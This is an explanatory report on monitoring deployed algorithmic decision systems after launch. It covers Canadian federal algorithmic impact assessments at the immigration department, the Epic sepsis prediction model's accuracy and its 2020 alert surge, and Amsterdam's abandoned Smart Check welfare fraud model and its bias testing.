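Whatever a system's score, departments must develop processes to monitor its outcomes "on a scheduled basis", to guard against unintended results and check compliance with the law. This avoids one weakness of a graded system, since a low score cannot exempt anyone from monitoring, but the monitoring duty is also no stricter for a level IV system than for a level I system.

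The duty is incomplete when judged by the five marks of an operational description. The directive gives it an owner by making an assistant deputy minister, or another official whom the deputy head names, responsible for meeting it, but leaves the measure and the trigger to the department. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told parliamentarians that departments had looked for the standard they needed to meet and that "unfortunately, that wasn't developed", according to openparliament.ca.

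The 2025 questionnaire helps more with records. Departments must state whether they can detect changes in performance over time and have a process for updating the system in response. They must also state whether they log changes to the model and can identify which version supported each decision. With such a log, a department could quickly find every applicant affected by a faulty update like the one in the European example. But a department that answers "no" to the question about detecting performance changes only loses the points and has to explain why it doesn't monitor for them.

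Departments must review, approve and update the assessment on a schedule they choose, and also when the system's functionality or scope changes. The secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that are at level III or IV, affect many people, or operate in a quickly changing environment. If the department began using its hiring software for promotions, it would have to update the assessment because the scope had changed. It would not have to do so for a gradual change in who applies for its jobs, unless it noticed the change during a scheduled review.

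Departments must publish the final results in English and French on the Open Government Portal, the federal site for public data, before the system goes into production. Readers can therefore see each answer and the points it received, which Colorado's law would have kept private. Departments must also publish information on how effective and efficient the system is.

### What the immigration department published

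Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has published several assessments. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) covers two tools for people who apply for work permits from inside Canada. The tools follow rules that staff wrote and do not use machine learning. They approve the eligibility of routine applicants and send the other files to officers. They cannot refuse anyone, and an officer makes the final decision on every file.

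The raw score was 52 and the mitigation score 35, too low for a deduction under the version then in use. That put the tools at level II. The directive allows software to make final decisions at that level, so IRCC's practice is stricter than the directive requires.

IRCC says its ongoing quality assurance process checks whether officers would make the same positive decisions as the tools. Experienced officers, lawyers, data scientists and others also review the rules "at regular intervals". IRCC does not state the interval, the number of files it checks or the rate of disagreement that would lead it to suspend a tool.

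IRCC's claim that the comparison "ensures that biases have not been introduced by the tools" is too strong. As IRCC describes it, the check covers people whom the tools approved, and it would detect approvals that were too generous. It would not detect a rule that sent too many straightforward applications from one country to the slower manual queue. Those applicants might all eventually get their permits, but months after everyone else.

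Some of the scored answers are also generous. IRCC agreed that the stakes of the decisions were very high, which added four points, but rated the effect on applicants' economic interests as "little to no impact", reasoning that the tools cannot refuse anyone. The question was about the impact of the decision, though, and a work permit determines whether someone can earn a living in Canada. IRCC also scored no points for secrecy because the algorithm is not a trade secret, although it withholds the rules from the public to protect the immigration system. Both answers are defensible readings of the questions, but they show how much the total depends on whether officials assess the tool or the decision it supports.

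A later assessment, which IRCC published in November 2025, is more specific about monitoring. It covers a model that approves the eligibility of routine applicants for study permit extensions. Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) reports that IRCC plans scheduled audits that compare the model's approvals with human decisions, and that it checks error rates across demographic groups. Comparing groups could expose a biased queue, but only if IRCC counts it as an error when the model fails to approve a routine applicant.

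The model scored 58 for risk and 69 for mitigation, and IRCC placed it at level II. With today's maximum scores, 58 points is 34 per cent, which the deduction would lower to 29 per cent. The model would be at level II with or without the deduction.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps prioritise employment insurance work records a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and level I, the lowest level. Officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about the file, and a separate branch reviews contentious issues that clients have not declared. But level I requires no notice that software is used, so some clients will not know they have that reason to ask about their file.

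### Whether anyone updated or reviewed them

The Open Government Portal gives a release date and a modification date for each record, but a modified record is not necessarily a new assessment. IRCC released the work permit assessment in September 2023, and the record changed on November 22, 2024. The records for another work permit model and for tools that process privately sponsored refugees changed the same day, which looks more like an administrative edit than three reassessments.

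The study permit record changed on March 31, 2026, when IRCC apparently added a summary of its gender-based analysis, a federal method for examining how a project affects different groups of people. The summary is useful, but it doesn't show that anyone compared the model's results with the original answers. The portal could make this clear by showing what changed and the date of the last full review.

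Peer review does not fill this gap, because it takes place before launch. In IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, data scientists from the foreign ministry used documents that IRCC supplied to examine the completed questionnaire and a proposed plan for monitoring the model after deployment. Such reviewers can judge whether a plan is sensible, but they cannot know whether IRCC will follow it, and the directive doesn't require them to return a year later. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* also limits the choice of reviewers by requiring them to hold or be able to obtain a security clearance.

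### Whether applicants can tell

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compares IRCC's assessment of the system that sorts visitor visa applications with what applicants write about it online. The study used thousands of posts from Canadian immigration forums on Reddit, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. Although the assessment is public, applicants whom IRCC had refused, kept waiting for months or asked for more documents often could not tell whether the software had sorted their case. People with a bad experience are more likely to post, so the study cannot show how common this confusion is among all applicants.

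The directive's rules make the confusion understandable. IRCC's public notice, *Automation tools to improve processing for work permit extensions and PGWPs*, describes how its tools treat applications in general, which is the kind of notice level II requires. Applicants learn what role the system played in their own case only from the explanation that comes with a refusal. If the software sends an application to a slower queue and an officer approves it four months later, the applicant has no right to that explanation because the application wasn't refused.

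### How many systems have an assessment

Nobody appears to have published how many of the systems that need an assessment have one. Counting them would require a complete list of the systems the directive covers, and the government has only begun to assemble a wider list, the federal AI register. It had published an early version by late November 2025, compiled from published assessments, access to information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and other records. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* links to assessments for "some of our tools", but the department could still be complying fully if the directive does not cover the others.

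Members of Parliament have had to ask for this information. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023) records a question asking for each completed assessment, its date and impact level, and any finding that a department had failed to comply. Most of this could be permanently available in the register if every entry stated whether the directive applies and, if so, linked to the assessment. Outsiders could then distinguish exempt systems from those whose departments had not completed a required assessment.

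## Hospitals: what monitoring found in a sepsis warning system

Canadian departments publish their plans for monitoring but seldom publish the results. Results for one widely used sepsis warning system are public because researchers at hospitals that bought it measured how well it worked on their own patients.

The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff about sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. One in three patients who die in hospital have sepsis, according to a federal estimate that Malcom cites in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a University of Michigan news article. Early treatment matters, but doctors often can't tell at the time whether a patient has sepsis. Epic Systems, whose electronic record software runs in many US hospitals, released the model in 2018. About every 15 minutes, it uses the patient's record to calculate a score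 from 0 to 100. The hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Michigan Medicine, the university's hospital system, chose 6.

Epic is the model's provider, and each hospital is a deployer. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that Epic developed the model on data from three health care organisations, not including Michigan Medicine. Knowing how well it worked in Michigan therefore required measuring it there.

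### The check on Michigan's own patients

In a study published in June 2021, University of Michigan researchers compared the scores from Epic's sepsis prediction model with what patients' records later showed. The study covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7 per cent. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the main accuracy figure as 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents. The model missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases, although it generated alerts in 18 per cent of all hospitalisations.

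These figures are easier to follow when scaled down to 1,000 hospitalisations, with rounding:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags, here 22 of 66, or 33 per cent. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are right, here 22 of 181, or 12 per cent, so staff would have to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Negative predictive value is the share of patients without an alert who don't have sepsis, here 775 of 819, or 95 per cent. That figure is high mainly because most patients don't get sepsis, and a system that never sent an alert would have scored 93 per cent.

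The 0.63 is the area under the curve (AUC), which summarises performance across all alert thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table contains about 61,600 pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, and the model ranked roughly 63 per cent of them correctly.

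Only about 5 of the 22 correct alerts per 1,000 hospitalisations might have helped staff, because they flagged patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time (183 patients in the full data). In the other 17 cases, doctors had already acted promptly. The hospital would have had to follow up alerts in about 38 hospitalisations for each patient whom the software might have helped it treat sooner.

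### Why the supplier's figure was higher

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told Malcom that the two sides' results differed because they had defined sepsis differently, not because Epic had miscalculated. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said the model had in effect learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it.

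Kamran and colleagues used 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations to test how much this timing mattered. When they counted every score up to discharge, the AUC was 0.87. When they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, it fell to 0.62. When they then excluded all scores recorded after the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

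In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The original model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who gave them for suspected sepsis could raise the score and trigger an alert about what the doctor already suspected. An order for a blood culture is only a rough sign of suspicion, and the record contains less information early in a stay, which makes any prediction harder. Even so, the same software on the same patients scored 0.87 or 0.47 depending on which predictions the researchers counted. A hospital's promise to monitor "accuracy" therefore means little unless the hospital also specifies how early a warning must come to be useful.

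Epic told Fierce Healthcare that the 2021 analysis did not account for the tuning that hospitals must do before they use the model. It also said that Michigan's threshold was low, which suited a rapid response team trying to catch as many cases as possible, and that a higher one would give ward staff fewer false alarms. It denied that the model was secret, saying that customers' administrators could see the full formula.

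The objection about tuning is reasonable, but the one about the threshold is weaker because Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it could only have left more sepsis cases without an alert, and it would not have changed the AUC.

### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version in 2022. It had begun work on the update in February 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, so the study published that June cannot have been the only reason for the change. The new version uses an international consensus definition of sepsis instead of Epic's earlier one. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before clinical use.

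Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases in the analysis:

| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed | Positive predictive value |
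|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site, and this time the independent results were close to or better than Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The researchers found no major differences in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that followed from different rates of sepsis.

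The thresholds show why each hospital still has to measure the model's performance itself. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its sepsis cases, probably far fewer. The model also performed worse at the two sites that consisted only of large specialist centres, where patients have more complicated illnesses. An earlier study of the original version, covering more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, also found that performance depended on the hospital, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

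The 60 per cent figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour if no count is available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would reduce the share of cases the model caught to about 42 per cent. False alarms also remain common. Staff would have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

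Hospitals benefit from the improved version only if they switch to it. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 still used the original.

### The alert surge of 2020

Michigan had found another problem before it published its accuracy study. Nurses reported that sepsis alerts had risen to levels that "felt untenable", as Singh put it in Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

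Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They compared two weeks, one beginning three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case and the other beginning three weeks after it. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35 per cent, mainly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent.

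Michigan's case is often used as an example of drift. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious and explain that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That is plausible, since a fever in April 2020 often meant COVID-19. But the 24-hospital study did not measure accuracy, and it offers another explanation for the higher share of patients with alerts: those still in hospital were sicker on average. The surge therefore shows that the inputs had changed, but not how many of the additional alerts were wrong.

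The pause was justified either way. Nurses who can't keep up with alerts will start to ignore them, including correct ones, and hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis. Michigan was also able to stop because its doctors still diagnosed sepsis themselves and the software had added little. By the time of the 2026 study, the four health systems depended on the alerts for patient care, so they could not run both versions silently for comparison. Hospitals in that position would find it harder to suspend a failing model.

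Of the five marks of an operational description, Michigan had a named owner (a committee that governed clinical AI), an action (the pause) and a trigger (the nurses' complaints). Counting alerts might have prompted action sooner, and it would not have required any diagnoses. In the week that began 14 days after the first case, the share of patients with an alert across the 24 hospitals reached 15 per cent. A trigger at 12 per cent would have started an investigation about a week before Michigan's pause. A trigger based on the total number of alerts would have been slower, because the fall in patient numbers hid part of the change. That week the total was only 13 per cent higher than in the week of the first case.

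Finlayson and colleagues recommend that clinicians report when the model's predictions conflict with their own judgement. The committee should acknowledge each report and tell the clinician what it did in response. It should also use technical checks to find changes that ward staff may not see, such as a software update that redefines one of the model's inputs.

### Why a useful warning can look wrong

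Alerts are easy to count, but their accuracy is hard to measure after launch because a good warning can change the patient's outcome. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the record will then show a false alarm.

Suppose a system sends alerts for 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40 of the 100 would develop sepsis, as would 20 of the 900 patients without an alert. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent 30 cases:

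| | If nobody had acted | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis among the 100 with an alert | 40 | 10 |
| Sepsis among the 900 without | 20 | 20 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 33% |
| Negative predictive value | 98% | 98% |

A hospital board that saw only the right-hand column might switch off a system that had just prevented half of all its sepsis cases.

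Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, demonstrated the effect by simulating treatments that prevented some of the outcomes a published hospital model had predicted. The model's measured AUC dropped as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although its real ability to predict had not changed. They also proved that the negative predictive value stays correct, as it does in the table, if the model influences doctors only through its alerts. A hospital can therefore track how many patients without an alert develop sepsis, even when its other figures are unreliable.

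Sepsis alerts can also distort the figures in the opposite direction. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient showed signs of organ damage. If an alert prompts those orders, it can help create the diagnosis it is then credited with predicting. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which is somewhat reassuring. But the two errors could still cancel each other out and leave the accuracy figure steady.

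### Ways to measure it anyway

A hospital can't solve the problem by looking only at untreated patients, since doctors chose whom to treat and the rest were probably less ill. The best time to measure is before launch. Finlayson and colleagues suggest running a model silently in a new setting, so that it calculates scores but nobody can see or act on them. The results give the hospital a baseline for later comparisons.

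After launch, the hospital could withhold alerts for a random selection of patients and measure the system's accuracy on them. Doctors would still treat any sepsis they noticed themselves. Ansari and colleagues consider this method accurate but ethically troubling once staff have come to rely on the alerts, because patients without alerts may be at greater risk. The objection is weakest when a hospital first introduces a system or replaces one version with another, because nobody yet knows whether patients are better off with the new one.

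In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) discuss temporarily pausing the intervention instead. This also gives an unbiased result, but a hospital with a team whose only job is to respond to the model would have to find them other work during the pause. Choosing the weeks of the pause at random would make a winter surge in infections less likely to distort the comparison.

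Randomised trials are expensive, but the usual method measures accuracy only on patients who received no intervention. Chen and colleagues also use the treated patients. From the untreated group, they estimate how likely each treated patient would have been to suffer the outcome without help. They then calculate accuracy for the treated patients in two ways, once by weighting patients based on those estimates and once by correcting for the estimated effect of treatment. They average the two results and combine that average with the result from the untreated group. In their tests, this method was better at identifying the more accurate of two models than using the untreated group alone, which would be useful to a small hospital with few sepsis cases.

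A hospital could also compare wards with and without alerts. Wards treat different patients, so the hospital should choose at random which wards get the alerts first. Nurses who move between wards may still bring habits learned from the alerts to wards without them, which would make the alerts' effect look smaller than it is.

Where randomisation is impossible, the alert threshold can provide a comparison. Patients who score just above and just below it are much alike, but only those above it trigger an alert. If those patients do better, the alert probably helped. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) develops this approach, called regression discontinuity, for models that keep learning after launch. The method measures whether the alert and the treatment together benefit patients, not whether the score is accurate. It should work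 best for a score that doctors calculate once, whereas Epic's model recalculates so often that a patient just below the threshold may be above it within half an hour.

Ansari and colleagues propose a statistical correction that doesn't require withholding alerts. They estimate how many cases the additional treatment prevented and add those back. In the example above, sepsis is recorded in 10 per cent of patients with an alert. Adding the 30 prevented cases among those 100 patients restores the true figure of 40 per cent. But to know that the number is 30, the hospital needs a reliable estimate of what treatment achieves, and no test can rule out hidden differences between treated and untreated patients. The method also applies only to models that make one prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it can't be used on the continuous scores of Epic's model as they stand.

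Doctors can instead read a random sample of patient charts, the standard researchers use to judge automatic definitions of sepsis. A reviewer can see whether the treating doctor already suspected sepsis when the alert came, which a count of outcomes can't show. Missed cases take more work to find because, at Michigan's 2021 rates, 50 charts of patients without an alert would contain only about three cases of sepsis.

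Deaths are the outcome that matters most, but they are a poor measure of a model's accuracy. As Ansari and colleagues point out, deaths may fall because of the season or other changes in care. An accurate model may also fail to reduce deaths because staff distrust it. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, found that alert systems of various kinds were associated with a 19 per cent lower risk of death across 18 studies. That is encouraging for alert systems in general, but it doesn't establish that Epic's model saves lives, and the four-site study of the new version was not designed to test this.

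A realistic minimum for most hospitals would be a silent run before launch, a daily count of alerts, a record of sepsis among patients without alerts, and a regular sample of charts. None of these requires withholding an alert from anyone who would otherwise have received it.

### How many hospitals monitor

The most cited survey figures come from a study published in January 2025. According to the University of Minnesota's summary, about 65 per cent of 2,425 US hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of the hospitals that did, 61 per cent evaluated the models for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias.

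Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal report, have newer data. By 2024, 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records. Those hospitals gave these answers:

| Activity in 2024 | For all or most models | For some or a few | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
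| Evaluating bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

The share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models for bias appears to have risen from 44 to 57 per cent in a year, a substantial improvement. The higher figure of 74 per cent also counts hospitals that checked fewer of their models, so it is probably not comparable with the 44 per cent.

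The hospitals described their own practices, and only about half of those invited took part. The figures also don't show what a hospital counted as monitoring, so a yearly look at one chart and a daily count of alerts could both qualify. Nearly one in five respondents did not know whether anyone monitored the models after launch. This may be the most revealing result, because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's technology, typically its chief information officer.

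In 74 per cent of hospitals, more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and in a quarter, four groups were. Several reviewers may notice more problems, but each may also assume that another will act. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to use predictive AI, and those that did were less likely to check it locally. These hospitals may have the most to gain from simple methods.

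### What the health sector expects

According to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on medical software emphasises statistically valid monitoring of performance in real use. The FDA mainly regulates the companies that make medical devices, so this guidance reaches hospitals largely through their suppliers. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that the agency has cleared a sepsis warning device from Bayesian Health, but clearance does not establish which alert threshold suits a particular hospital's patients.

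In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, issued joint guidance for hospitals. Its recommendations include ongoing quality monitoring, but they are voluntary.

Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, want policymakers to consider requiring vendors of health care AI to set up monitoring after launch. Vendors could compare alert rates across all their customers and might notice a surge before any single hospital did. They would still need hospitals to tell them how staff were responding, since the same number of alerts may be manageable on one ward and overwhelming on another.

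## Amsterdam: a welfare fraud model stopped after a live trial

Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, a model for picking out welfare applications that seemed worth investigating, after a live trial in 2023. The city had measured the model's fairness and corrected it before launch, but when it measured again in the trial, it found that the model was unfair despite the correction. Many hospitals, by contrast, kept Epic's original sepsis model for years after researchers found that it performed poorly.

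Outsiders can rarely follow such a project so closely. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of systems that governments use. Amsterdam, however, let journalists test its model. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and they published their findings in June 2025. The Pulitzer Center also published MIT Technology Review's account, as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the statistics.

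The city had good reason to be careful. A national algorithm had helped cause a scandal in which authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the Dutch government resigned over it in 2021. In 2020, a court in The Hague had found another national fraud detection system unlawful. Amsterdam had also once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated an applicant's education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

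### How the model worked

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. The investigators may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or make home visits, sometimes unannounced. In more than half of these investigations, they find no wrongdoing. The Smart Check model was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that investigators would investigate fewer people and find errors more often.

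According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city mainly wanted to keep people out of debt, because recipients must repay any benefits they were not entitled to. It projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. It chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so that staff can see which inputs raised a score. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went on to further investigation.

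*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes the guardrails. An enforcement officer first checked whether a flagged application needed investigating. If it did, a second officer investigated, and an employee of another department made the final decision. Staff also had training and written instructions against relying too much on the model. Smart Check could therefore lead to an investigation, but it could not refuse anyone benefits.

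The training data were a weak point. They came from 3,400 past investigations and so covered only people whom the city had already chosen to investigate, which meant the model could reproduce any prejudice in that choice. More than half of these cases counted as "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

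### Approvals and objections before launch

Before the trial, the city completed a data protection impact assessment, a human rights assessment for algorithms and an AI impact assessment. The consultancy Deloitte, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the city's data protection officer all approved the project.

The Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021, about two years after design began. The city responded to its comments by reducing the number of inputs and removing age as an input. The members still objected after two more meetings, and in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". They considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Paul de Koning, who managed the trial,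 thought there was too much emotion in the group for it ever to support the idea.

The city went ahead. Its guidance, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, now presents the project as an example of participation and calls the members' input "valuable", but doesn't mention that the members had asked the city to stop.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, objected in early 2023. He argued that correcting for migration background would not guarantee fair treatment of, for example, women with a migration background, and that such combined biases would be hard to detect. The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the trial. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member from the Green Party, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

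The city was more open with outsiders. It released code, documentation and several versions of the model in response to a records request. Privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, officials ran them on the real data, and the city returned the totals. This method requires some trust in the city. When officials repeated parts of their analysis, the results did not exactly match the city's earlier bias report, although Lighthouse Reports found them substantively the same.

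The public register has been less useful to citizens. Its Smart Check entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still describes it as treating groups more equally than the existing process and judging applications better than staff. The entry omits the trial's results.

### Which mistakes count

To test for bias, the city had to decide which mistakes to compare. An applicant was "wrongly flagged" if the model marked the application for investigation and human experts saw no need for one. These are the results for the first version of the model, converted to 1,000 applicants in each group:

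| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose to measure mistaken flags as a share of all applicants in each group. It reasoned that an unjustified investigation harms the person investigated, so every group should bear the same burden. On that measure, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants. As a share of flagged applicants, mistakes were more common among Dutch applicants, but the city rejected that measure as too narrowly concerned with efficiency.

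No correction was likely to satisfy every measure at once. The table implies that 530 of the 1,000 Dutch applicants needed no investigation, but only 403 of the non-Dutch. If a corrected model wrongly flagged 150 people in each group, the city's measure would be equal, but a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have a 37 per cent chance of being flagged, against 28 per cent for a Dutch one. This conflict arises whenever groups need investigation at different rates and the model makes mistakes. It is uncertain whether the groups differed that much, given how subjective the label was.

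### The correction

The city ran the first version in May 2022 on applications from the previous year. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 per cent more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women. Nationality and gender were not inputs, so the model must have picked up these patterns from other characteristics.

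The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction from the model, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. It gave more weight to Western applicants whose cases had warranted investigation and to non-Western applicants whose cases had not, and less weight to the remaining cases. Problem cases were less concentrated among non-Western applicants in the adjusted data, so the model was less likely to treat characteristics common in that group as signs of risk.

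In testing, the reweighted model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally often, and internal tests found it 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had not tried to correct the bias against men, which remained. The gap between the groups in the share of flags that were wrong also widened. Lighthouse Reports found that even before the reweighting, the model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than people without children, and that the reweighting widened this gap. The city said it had not checked whether applicants had children, so its bias report could not have revealed the problem.

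### The live trial

The city then used the corrected model to score nearly 1,600 new applications, and a flag could lead to a real investigation. The trial ran from April to July 2023 according to the Algorithm Register, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.

The city had set two criteria. The model had to treat applicants without bias, and it had to identify applications worth investigating better and more fairly than caseworkers did. It failed on both. It flagged more applications than caseworkers would have, instead of fewer, and the chance that a flagged application really needed investigating barely changed. The pattern of bias had also reversed:

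| Who screened the applications | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First version, in testing | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected version, in testing | About equal | Men |
| Corrected version, in the live trial | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold of 0.56 was too low, because the training data contained far more problem cases than real applications do. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but it may not have removed the bias.

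Chance may also explain part of the gap. If the applicants had been half men and half women, and the model had wrongly flagged one man in ten, a 22 per cent gap would mean about 80 men and 98 women wrongly flagged. Chance alone could produce that difference, and a confidence interval would have shown how much uncertainty remained.

It is also unclear how directly the city compared the model with caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so no direct comparison was possible. The register entry may explain why these accounts differ, since it describes an officer checking the model's flags. An officer who knows that the model flagged an application is not screening it independently. The finding that the model did no better than caseworkers may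 therefore rest partly on their results with earlier applicants. The city could have avoided this doubt by having caseworkers screen a random half of the applications without seeing the scores.

### The decision to stop

De Koning said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and others on the project did not think they had to scrap the model for that reason, and wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and refine it. But in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." He explained some months later that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias".

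The trial had already ended by then, in September 2023 according to the register, so the alderman's decision prevented a second round rather than stopping a model in use. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the model was finally shelved in autumn 2024, a year later than the other accounts.

Amsterdam had four of the five marks of an operational description: measures, an official with the authority to act, an action he was willing to take, and records that outsiders could check. The published accounts mention no trigger, such as a gap between groups that would oblige the city to stop. Groot Wassink made the cautious choice and stopped the model, but another alderman could have read the same results and granted the extra 12 months.

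The city estimated the project's cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The first figure is rough because existing teams did much of the work. The total is less than a quarter of what the city had hoped to save in one year, which helps explain why the project seemed worth trying. IJmker recalled a colleague asking whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people personally.

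Applications went back to caseworkers, although the city's own test had found that the caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that going back to caseworkers was also a decision. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by the time the investigation was published.

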